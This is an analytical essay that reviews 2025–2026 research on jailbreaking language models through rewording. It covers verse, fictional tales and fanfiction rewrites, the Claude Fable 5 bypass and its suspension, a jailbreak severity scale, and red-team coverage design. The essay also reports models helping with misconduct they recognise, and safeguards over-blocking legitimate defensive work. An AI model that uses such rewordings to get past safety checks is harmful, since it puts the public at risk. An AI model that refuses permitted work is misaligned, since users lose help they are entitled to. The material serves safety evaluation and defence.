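If models' abilities extend to more requests than their refusals do, models should sometimes identify wrongdoing and help with it anyway. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) describes a relevant experiment on eight models. When the researchers rewrote requests for help with research misconduct as questions about whether the action was acceptable, refusals rose from 52% to 88%. The models identified at least 94% of the rewritten requests as misconduct, so the rewriting hadn't hidden the wrongdoing. The comparison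 is a little unfair, because a model can refuse a question about acceptability just by answering "no". Still, a model's ability to identify misconduct clearly didn't determine whether it would help.

Other changes of wording make no visible difference. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 100 requests rewritten to change only who would benefit. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 76.5% of the self-serving versions and 74.8% of the versions that would help other people. The confidence interval allows a difference of several points in either direction, but not one close to the 36 points in the misconduct study.

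### Models from 2026

The broadest test on 2026 models comes from Icaro Lab, which MLex describes as a joint project of Sapienza University of Rome and DEXAI, a company that evaluates AI safety. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) uses harmful requests from AILuminate, a public benchmark by MLCommons. A DeepSeek model rewrote them in five styles: a cyberpunk tale, bureaucratic prose, a fragmented text, a theological debate and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. The researchers then sent the rewritten requests to 31 models.

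The models gave unsafe answers to 3.84% of the plain requests and 55.14% of the rewritten ones. The memoir worked least often (36.83%) and the theological debate most often (64.68%). The differences between models were even larger. The table shows how often some of the best-known models gave unsafe answers to rewritten requests.

| Model | All hazards | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Cyber offence |
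|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2% | 0.0% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2% | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% | 61.4% | 77.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.5% | 90.7% | 75.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 77.2% | 80.0% | 77.9% |

The two zeros are impressive, but judging from the percentages, each seems to be based on only about 45 prompts. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. Anthropic's safety classifiers may also have contributed to the zeros, because the researchers used the companies' ordinary interfaces.

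Each prompt in this benchmark changes the request's style and also sets a scholarly task, such as interpreting the fragments or resolving the debate. Galisai and colleagues say they exploit competing objectives as well as mismatched generalisation. The 51-point gap therefore reflects the combined effect of the style and the task.

The grading probably widens the gap too. Under the published instructions, the judge sees only the model's answer, not the original request, and must choose "unsafe" when uncertain. The same rule applied to both conditions, but it matters more for the rewritten requests because four paragraphs interpreting a theological dispute are harder to classify than a flat refusal.

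OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since that test, but a newer model doesn't always resist rewording better. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that Franco's single persuasive rewrite succeeded on 0.42% of requests to Fable 5 and 7.63% of requests to the newer Fable 5.1, though the attacker model also changed. The rewrite adds reasons to help, so it changes more than style.

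### Stories that carry the request

In *Voices Across Registers*, Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026), who have no apparent link to Icaro Lab, used a language model to turn 290 harmful requests into prompts for short scenes in twelve fanfiction subgenres. Across eight models, mostly small open ones, these prompts succeeded 73.1% of the time, compared with an average of 27.8% for six older templates, one of them based on poetry. A version spread over four turns reached 92.4%.

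The fanfiction prompts were longer than the older templates, which might have helped them, so Luo and colleagues lengthened the templates to match. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In their statistical model, which adjusts for length, the fanfiction prompts still had about six times the templates' odds of success. This is a better control than most studies of style have. However, the experiment compares attacks only with other attacks, so it can't show how much worse the models' answers were than their answers to plain requests. The grading also favored the attacker, because an attack counted as a success if only two of four judges said it had worked.

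*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 handwritten cyberpunk stories as attacks. The target model had to analyse each story using the folklorist Vladimir Propp's scheme for Russian folktales, which treats every tale as a sequence of standard functions, such as the hero receiving guidance. The average success rate across 26 models was 71.3%. The paper gives this figure for all 40 stories in one place and for the ten most effective prompts in another, so the figure may overstate how well a typical story works.

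The stories also contained elements of the harmful procedure, which the model had to reconstruct in its analysis. Part of an "unsafe" answer could therefore have come from the attacker. Graders would need to compare the answer with the story to see how much the model had added.

### The poetry study

Icaro Lab first tested requests rewritten as verse. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine companies in November 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results therefore describe models that their developers have since replaced.

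The researchers wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian. Each poem sets a short metaphorical scene and ends with one explicit instruction. The paper's harmless sample describes a baker's oven and then asks how to make a layered cake. The real poems were about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems.

On average, 62% of the answers to the handwritten poems were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems and GPT-5 nano to none. Results also varied by subject, with two of the cyberattack poems working on 84% of the models and a poem about psychological abuse working on 24%. With only 20 poems, each one changes a model's score by five percentage points, and GPT-5 nano's true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%.

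For a larger test, the researchers took all 1,200 English prompts from AILuminate, which cover 12 hazard categories. The model DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into verse in a single pass, using five of the handwritten poems as examples of style. The researchers discarded the poems (under 1%) that had drifted into a different hazard category. Every model then answered both the prose and the verse, producing about 60,000 answers.

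An answer counted as unsafe if at least two of three open-weight models classified it that way. Five people also supplied 2,100 labels for a sample of 600 answers, and the researchers report strong agreement between their labels and the models'.

The average rate of unsafe answers rose from 8.08% for requests in prose to 43.07% for requests in verse. It rose in every hazard category, most for privacy (8.07% to 52.78%) and least for sexual content (11.90% to 36.54%). It also rose for 24 of the 25 models and fell for the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2.27% to 0.60%.

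### How large is the increase?

The answer depends on how one measures it. In the table below, the first three columns of figures come from the study. The last two follow from them, where $p$ is the rate of unsafe answers in prose and $v$ the rate in verse:

$$\text{multiple} = \frac{v}{p}, \qquad \text{share of safe answers lost} = \frac{v-p}{1-p}.$$

| Provider | Prose | Verse | Increase in points | Multiple | Safe answers lost |
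|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.90% | 72.04% | 62.1 | 7.3 | 69% |
| Google | 8.86% | 65.76% | 56.9 | 7.4 | 62% |
| Qwen | 6.32% | 62.20% | 55.9 | 9.8 | 60% |
| Mistral AI | 21.89% | 70.65% | 48.8 | 3.2 | 62% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.05% | 52.20% | 46.1 | 8.6 | 49% |
| Meta | 8.32% | 46.51% | 38.2 | 5.6 | 42% |
| xAI | 11.88% | 34.99% | 23.1 | 2.9 | 26% |
| OpenAI | 1.76% | 8.71% | 7.0 | 4.9 | 7% |
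| Anthropic | 2.11% | 5.24% | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3% |

Mistral's models gave unsafe answers to seven poems in ten, and OpenAI's to fewer than one in ten. OpenAI's rate nevertheless grew more between prose and poems, almost fivefold compared with threefold for Mistral. Comparing companies by this growth favours those whose models were already unsafe in prose, since a rate that starts at 22% can't grow more than about fivefold.

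For somebody worried about misuse, the rate of unsafe answers to verse matters most, followed by the share of safe answers lost. The multiple is still useful for showing that style affected even OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which on average were several times as likely to give an unsafe answer to verse as to prose.

The paper's abstract says that verse produced success rates up to 18 times higher than prose, but its introduction says up to three times. The larger figure fits one model, Qwen3 Max, whose success rate rose from 2.93% to 55.44%. The average increase was a little over fivefold. News reports and later papers have mostly repeated the 18-fold figure.

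The ratios in the fanfiction study are similarly hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues report that two defences increased the ratio of fanfiction's success to that of the older templates. The ratio could rise even if both defences made fanfiction less effective, provided that they weakened the templates proportionally more.

### Weak points in the poetry study

One of the study's hypotheses calls for pairs of poems and prose requests with the same intent, but the paper gives no prose results for the 20 handwritten poems behind the 62% figure. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the 62% is due to verse. A caption calls these poems the "Top 20", which could mean that the researchers chose the best from a larger set. If so, the selection would have inflated the rate.

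In a later experiment, Sorokoletova and colleagues from the same lab made the missing comparison on one model and found almost no difference between poems and prose, which gives some reason for concern. They put 20 matched pairs of poems and prose requests, on the same four subjects, to the open model Qwen3-14B and graded the answers by hand. Seven of the poems and six of the prose requests got unsafe answers. These may not be the original poems, and one model's answers to 20 pairs can't rule out a sizeable effect.

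The 1,200 conversions do have a baseline and are much stronger evidence. On the same Qwen model, Sorokoletova and colleagues got unsafe answers to 46.92% of such conversions and 10.44% of the prose originals, close to the averages in the first study. However, the evidence is weakened because one model wrote all 1,200 conversions from a single instruction.

That instruction may have changed the requests as well as their form. According to the 2025 paper, the instruction forbade enriching the harmful content. Sorokoletova and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1 for their own conversions, but their published version of the instruction tells the model to bring out the harm in the original and to ask for practical guidance. With that wording, a vague question about a crime could become a poem that asks how to commit it. If the first study used similar wording, some of the rise from 8% to 43% comes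 from more demanding requests. One way to check would be to turn the finished poems back into plain prose and send those too.

The "unsafe" label is also broad. It covers both useful technical detail and mere "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request", so the rates measure willingness as well as help. The same definition applied to the prose answers, so it can't explain the whole difference, but poems may attract more answers that play along without giving anything usable. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that model judges tend to overcount unsafe answers, yet they conclude that their own rates are probably a lower bound, even though overcounting would make the rates too high.

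All three judges were also among the 25 models under test, and DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the verse. This overlap looks like a problem, but it is unclear which way it would bias the results, and no judge could decide a verdict alone.

The paper also has smaller errors. The text gives the success rate against the Claude models as 45% to 55%, while the table shows 10% to 45%. The introduction says that people checked 5% of the answers, but 600 out of 60,000 is 1%. These errors don't threaten the main result, but they suggest that readers should take figures from the tables rather than the prose.

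*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (Queiroz, 2025) criticises the poetry study from the perspective of literary studies. The study treats "poetry" as one thing and doesn't vary metre, rhyme or line breaks, so it can't show which of them matters. It also covers only English and Italian. Queiroz argues that Portuguese, with its flexible syntax and traditions such as *cordel* and *repente*, might be either more or less vulnerable, but offers no measurements. Queiroz also suggests that experimental prose could work better than verse because it would be harder for models to recognise.

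The nearest thing to an independent check is the poetry template among Luo and colleagues' older attacks. It succeeded about 35% of the time across their eight models, broadly in line with the 43% for machine-written verse. But the results differ widely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model both studies tested. Luo and colleagues' template succeeded on 15% to 20% of requests, compared with 67% for machine-written verse and 100% for handwritten poems. Their Gemini figures seem to rest on only about 30 requests, and the two studies used different requests and judges. Even so, the success of poetry attacks evidently depends a great deal on who or what writes the poem.

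### Why would verse work?

In December 2025, Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers behind the poetry study, told the broadcaster DW that the team didn't yet know whether the verse, the rhyme or the metaphor made the attack work. According to DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025), the idea came from adversarial suffixes, odd strings of text that researchers compute to make a model misbehave. Pierucci suggested that such a suffix might be a bit like poetry for an AI.

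Sorokoletova and colleagues then tested individual poetic devices on Qwen3-14B, using 30 pairs of poems and prose requests. They removed one device at a time from the poems and added it to the prose. No single device was decisive, and adding or removing one changed the verdict in only about 16% of cases.

In the most informative test, adding rhyme to the prose requests turned seven of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but the rhyme itself wasn't responsible. To make the lines rhyme, the researchers had replaced words that models typically treat as warning signs. When they put the harmful vocabulary back into the poems and took it out of the prose, the verdicts changed consistently. This suggests that refusal depends partly on particular words, which verse tends to avoid. It also fits Xue and colleagues' finding that models learn to refuse in response to linguistic cues.

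Vocabulary is probably only part of the explanation. In one example, the researchers removed most of the metrical devices from a poem and the attack still worked. The model refused only after they removed nearly everything poetic. They conclude that the effect comes from several irregularities combined, including the loss of warning words.

Evidence from Qwen counts against another theory, that the model doesn't realise it is reading a poem or is confused by it. Sorokoletova and colleagues recorded the model's attention, which is how strongly it draws on each part of the prompt while writing an answer. From these records, a simple classifier could tell verse from prose 98.5% of the time, but safe outcomes from unsafe ones only about 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. So the model clearly has information about the form, but its attention only weakly predicts whether it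 will refuse. The decision may take place in parts of the network that the researchers didn't examine.

Length is another possible explanation for the poems' success, and it deserves more attention than it gets. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose requests. When Luo and colleagues lengthened their poetry template, its success rate rose from 36% to 46% on one benchmark and from 34% to 41% on the other. The added text may have had effects beyond length, but comparing short prose with long verse changes both length and style at once.

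Competing objectives could explain why tales draw more unsafe answers than poems. GPT-5, one of the models tested on both of Icaro Lab's handwritten sets, gave unsafe answers to 10% of the poems and 43% of the tales. The tales add a fictional frame and an analytical task, so the result is consistent with a task pulling the model away from refusing. But the tales also contain part of the harmful content, and no experiment here varied the task alone.

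In the poetry study, GPT-5 nano resisted the poems better than GPT-5 mini, which resisted them better than GPT-5. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a weaker model may fail to work out what the poem is asking for. Under their grading rules, a vague remark about what the poem describes counts as safe. If so, the small models weren't more robust in any useful sense, and their advantage should shrink as small models get better at reading. Results for the tales, which use ordinary prose, differed only slightly by model size.

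All these explanations could be partly true. The vocabulary explanation has the best experimental support, but that support comes from one 14-billion-parameter model with its reasoning mode switched off. The same mechanism may not operate in Claude or GPT models, which respond to verse so differently. Separating the causes would require testing pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect.

### Do all providers' tests miss style?

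The poetry study concludes that current safety training doesn't generalise across styles. However, the differences between providers suggest that their tests don't all have the same gap. On the same 1,200 conversions, Anthropic's models lost 3% of their safe answers and DeepSeek's lost 69%. Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the lower level of loss before the study came out, so they can't have done so by training on its poems.

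These developers' low rates don't prove that they had tested verse, either. Broad safety training, a classifier in front of the model, or a tendency to refuse anything strange might produce the same result. The study included no harmless poems, which would have shown whether the models refused strange requests in general.

The spread shows that a model's score on plain requests reveals little about how it handles the same requests in verse. Qwen3 Max and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 2.93% and 2.27% of the prose prompts, so a reader would have called them equally safe. In verse, the rates were 55.44% and 0.60%. Google, DeepSeek and Qwen either did not test their models on anything like these poems, or saw the weakness and released the models anyway.

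The table below gives the range of unsafe answers in each of Icaro Lab's tests for the two best performers, the Claude and GPT models. It leaves out OpenAI's open-weight models. The first three rows cover the same six models, and the last row mostly covers newer ones.

| Attack | Claude models | GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written verse, 2025 | 0.6% to 9.7% | 1.5% to 6.1% |
| Handwritten poems, 2025 | 10% to 45% | 0% to 10% |
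| Tales with an analysis task, January 2026 | 33% to 56% | 35% to 43% |
| Five humanities styles, April 2026 | 9.2% to 25.5% | 22.5% to 30.2% |

The tests differ in subject matter and grading, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But an Anthropic employee who had tested only machine-written verse would have had good reason to think the company's models could resist requests rewritten in another style, and the handwritten poems would have shown otherwise. The GPT-5 models resisted both kinds of poem but not the tales.

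The researchers offered all nine companies their full dataset before publication. By early December 2025 only Anthropic had answered, saying that it was reviewing the study, according to Farrant (2025) in *Poetry can trick AI chatbots into ignoring safety rules, new research shows*. eWeek's *AI's Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* reports that Google DeepMind has said it is updating its filters to look past artistic form, and that Meta declined to comment. In April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave unsafe answers to 73% of the humanities prompts.

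Verse is now a known attack, so a good score on it will be weak evidence that a model can resist the next style. Icaro Lab ran all four of its tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, whose rate of unsafe answers was 0.6% for machine-written verse, 10% for handwritten poems, 25.5% for the humanities styles and 33% for the tales.

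## Claude Fable 5: a bypass found within days of release

The case of Claude Fable 5 shows in unusual detail what a company looked for before a release and what others found afterwards. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, saying that its testers had found no universal jailbreak. Within days, researchers at Amazon got past a block by presenting the work as defensive, a much simpler kind of rewording than verse. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from all users until July 1.

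### What Anthropic tested before launch

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use. Anthropic reports in the models' system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a working Firefox exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's safeguards are supposed to keep that ability from ordinary users. A detector screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a classifier. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, an Anthropic product manager said the settings were "deliberately more conservative", so some legitimate work would also go to Opus.

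Most of the red-teamers worked on a set of offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, writing ransomware or taking over a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that two older models could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the safeguards had worked rather than that the model lacked skill. The testers looked for both *narrow*, or task-specific, jailbreaks, which get the model to complete one task, and *universal* jailbreaks, which unblock most or all of the tasks at once.

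| Tester | Target | Effort | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | Nothing |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one strategy, about five on another | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
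| 10a Labs | Not specified | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | Nothing |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no completed task |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | Nothing |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run, with rewinding | 5% of tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 |

Anthropic also named the US government among the red-teamers, but gave no results from its tests.

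At launch, Anthropic said that its bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak "in over 1,000 hours of testing", according to ITPro. In the system card, Anthropic puts the effort "on the order of 1,000 hours", which covers only the public contest, where participants attacked Opus 4.8. So the best-known figure about the testing of Fable 5 comes from a different model behind similar safeguards. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks through an API or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which real attackers can often do.

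UK AISI's result deserved more attention than it got. Within a few hours, its red-teamers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About two days later, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, though not reliably through a whole one, and they were still improving the attack when Anthropic released the model. The institute warns that its testing window was short and that the time taken doesn't measure robustness. But this much progress in days is a reason to expect that the attack could be improved further. Anthropic left UK AISI out of pre-release testing of the next version, Fable 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

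### The Amazon report and the export controls

According to CyberScoop, the Amazon researchers asked three Claude models to review open-source code with known vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused at first, but the researchers found a way around the refusal. The model then identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials about this on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and that at least five other companies also raised concerns. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and the model was unavailable by Friday night.

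The two sides disagree about what happened that Friday. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without details of the threat. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

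### Two readings of the same finding

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company said that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, it warned that applying the order's standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

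The government published little of its reasoning. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, saying the company had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. The government seems to have worried about what the model could do without its safeguards, while Anthropic looked at what the bypass had actually produced.

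The finding doesn't show which of them was right. The researchers used code with known vulnerabilities, which many models can find, so the result is weak evidence either way about whether the bypass unlocks anything special. A better test would apply the same technique to code whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find, and check whether Fable 5 finds them. Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-level ability, but it doesn't describe a test of this kind.

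Anthropic's description of the behavior as routine defensive work also fits the vulnerability reports better than the exploit. In a later post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fixing simple flaws is benign, and finding flaws that other models can find is "low-risk dual use". Developing exploits is "high-risk dual use", which the classifiers are supposed to block. By this classification, they should have blocked the exploit, though it was probably harmless.

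Most of the security experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, found the bypass easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk, Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune*. According to Techzine, she also denied that it was a jailbreak. More than a hundred experts asked the government in an open letter to withdraw the order. Moussouris says she is the only outside expert to have read the research, and she got her copy from Anthropic. The letter therefore mainly shows how much defenders wanted the model. In a post about it, Moussouris writes that its signatories would stake their reputations on this "whatever the paper says".

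The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the bypass, though the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted up to August, describes only one case of misuse of Fable or Mythos models, which involved distillation (copying a model through its outputs). But Anthropic chose which cases to publish and could only report misuse it noticed.

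### Was "no universal jailbreak" wrong?

The claim was true by Anthropic's definition, and the Amazon report doesn't contradict it. Getting a model to review code and write one simple exploit is much less than unblocking most offensive tasks.

Whether an attack counts as a universal jailbreak, however, depends on the definition. Xander Davies of UK AISI, speaking about *State of Jailbreaks*, describes universal jailbreaks as ones that let users carry out harmful processes needing many interactions with the model. UK AISI's early attack on Fable 5 did not meet that definition because it couldn't reliably complete long tasks. It might have met a looser definition that counted answers to a wide range of single questions, and Anthropic would then have had to change its headline claim at launch.

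"None found" also applied only to the testing done so far. Red-teamers had eventually broken every system covered in Davies's talk, although the time they needed against some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours. Anthropic expected somebody to find a universal jailbreak at some point, and expected the classifiers only to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

The tests could not register a finding like Amazon's. The bug bounty paid for completed offensive tasks, so someone who talked the model into reviewing known vulnerable code would probably have earned nothing, because Anthropic didn't consider that a serious failure. Gaps in coverage usually involve ways of asking, such as a missing style or language, but this one involved the choice of harms, at the border between work the company wanted to block and work it was willing to allow.

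The tests did give some warning about that border. ALICE found inconsistent blocking there, and both successes in the public bounty came on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses. Those participants had to reframe the question, among other things. A reader of the whole system card could have predicted that someone would soon get borderline work out of Fable 5 by describing it differently, but the launch announcement reported only that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

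After the order, Anthropic again encouraged this misreading by stating that it had not received any concerning narrow jailbreak "that led to a harmful result". But Trajectory Labs had used one to exploit a Firefox vulnerability, a task from Anthropic's own test set. Anthropic's statement is consistent with this if it covers only reports about Fable 5, since Trajectory Labs attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards. In that case, the 1,000 hours on Opus 4.8 shouldn't count as evidence for Fable 5's robustness either.

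In the week of the launch, people also disagreed about what counts as a jailbreak. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots that appeared to show Fable 5 giving forbidden help. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers came from another model, the rest contained only public information, and getting past Fable 5's own refusals doesn't disable the separate classifiers.

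Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the security company 0DIN ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks on three Claude models. Of these, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, where the suspension cut the test short. Anthropic's unnamed partner had tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 without success, but those tests concerned cyberattacks, and Hall doesn't say which subjects the 11 jailbreaks worked on. Some of them may have bypassed only the model's refusals, as Pliny's method apparently did. Hall also attributes the export controls to Pliny's jailbreak, but they followed Amazon's report.

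### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behavior in Amazon's report and says it now blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The remaining answers may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic also says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined both the new safeguards and the ones in place when the government took the system offline, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

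The 99% figure comes from a regression test on an attack that Anthropic had trained the classifier to stop, so it provides almost no evidence of how the classifier would handle the next attempt to pass off offensive work as defence. Anthropic also doesn't say how many prompts it used or how much they differed from the originals.

It is also unclear how much the repair improved security. A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If Opus 4.8 answers the request, the user gets much the same help. So if Anthropic was right about the bypass, the new classifier mostly blocks something harmless. If the government was right, security depends on whether related techniques can still reach the model's stronger abilities, and the 99% figure doesn't cover those techniques.

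Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the first version too restrictive. Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests in the system card's false-alarm test, but that test used single questions on sensitive subjects, so it doesn't show how often harmless requests are flagged in long programming sessions. In July, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" and argued that vulnerabilities don't disappear when a model refuses to look for them.

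Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that a later version, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says that its safeguards are as strong as before. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks prevented no harm.

### Grading how bad a jailbreak is

Part of the trouble in June was that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic therefore proposed a scale and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the scale is explicitly modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. The draft scores each jailbreak on four axes.

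| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

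The total score determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can't lower the level, but they can raise it if the total seems too low for the danger, for instance because the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

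A success rate doesn't include this information. A jailbreak that always extracts a common recipe has a 100% success rate but provides no capability gain. The scale could also make existing results easier to interpret. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks against Fable 5, and the company played this down because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. If it had graded each success, readers could have checked whether any were serious.

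Amazon's bypass was easy to use and apparently easy to find, so it would probably score high on the scale's last two axes. But on Anthropic's account it provided no capability gain, which makes it CJS-0. Anyone who gave it even one point for capability gain would have to count the other axes too, and would reach a higher total. The dispute with the government is therefore about the capability gain score, which the draft allows the company whose safeguards failed to assign.

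That is the most serious objection to providers grading their own failures. The rule against lowering a level doesn't help, because it applies only after the first score. Capability gain is also the axis that requires the most judgment, since an assessor has to decide which other tools an attacker could have used and how well they work. A provider facing a suspension has a strong incentive to find that weaker models can do the same. Anthropic may well have been right about that in June, but a score would be more credible if it came from someone who could test the claim independently. Anthropic has promised to notify government partners of significant jailbreaks and let them test its new safeguards, which would give them some of the access they need to do that.

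The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every scanner can detect the flaw. This makes sense for scoring a single jailbreak, but it also means that each company's score improves when its competitors release powerful models with weak safeguards, even though attackers are better off.

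Grading also depends on people reporting what they find. Anthropic opened a channel for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks at the same time, and anyone can use it without a confidentiality agreement. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the channel's openness but points out that it pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity. The grading scale is also limited to cybersecurity, with no levels for biology or for psychological manipulation, where Franco's attacks did so well against Fable 5.1.

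In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft. On November 10, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had already proposed its own rating system modelled on CVSS. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*). A shared scale would make it harder for one company to choose flattering criteria, but the Forum's members are the companies whose models the scale would grade.

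## Mapping coverage and publishing its gaps

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it announced how many hours testers had spent looking for a universal jailbreak. The number of hours doesn't show which hazards, attack families or languages they tried. A coverage map would, because it lists the ways a test can vary and records which combinations testers ran, so readers can also see which are untested.

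### Laying out the grid

A simple map might have five dimensions:

| Dimension | Number of values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 10 | Cybercrime, weapons, fraud |
| Attack family | 8 | None, role-play, encoding, persuasion |
| Style | 6 | Plain prose, verse, bureaucratic prose |
| Language | 5 | English, Hindi, Portuguese |
| Length | 2 | One message, or a conversation of several turns |

The families include "none" so that the map covers verse on its own as well as verse combined with role-play. Length needs its own row because a model can do well on single messages and badly in conversation. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, ran both kinds of test on a group of closed models, and the two tests ranked the models differently.

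Multiplying the values gives 10 × 8 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 4,800 combinations, or cells. System configuration is a sixth dimension, but testers usually want to compare configurations, such as the bare model and the model with its classifiers, so they should run the same prompts on each one. With three configurations, the grid has 14,400 cells.

One prompt per cell isn't enough. If an attack works one time in ten, a single prompt will miss it nine times in ten. Thirty prompts without a harmful answer would put the attack's true success rate below about 10%, by the rule of three. Testing all 4,800 cells this way would take 144,000 prompts for each configuration. That is about twice the number of attempts Franco made against Claude Opus 4.8, so a large company could afford it for static attacks. It could not afford a human red-teamer or a long automated search in every cell, so it needs a way to choose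 which cells get them.

### Covering every pair

Software testers have long had the same problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) recommends a method based on the observation that most software failures depend on only a few settings at once. In *pairwise testing*, every value of each dimension is tested at least once with every value of each other dimension. For example, at least one test must combine verse with Hindi, and at least one must combine encoding with a long conversation.

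The example grid contains 366 such pairs, and each test covers ten of them. The grid has 80 pairs that match a hazard with a family, and a test can cover at most one of these, so the design needs at least 80 tests.

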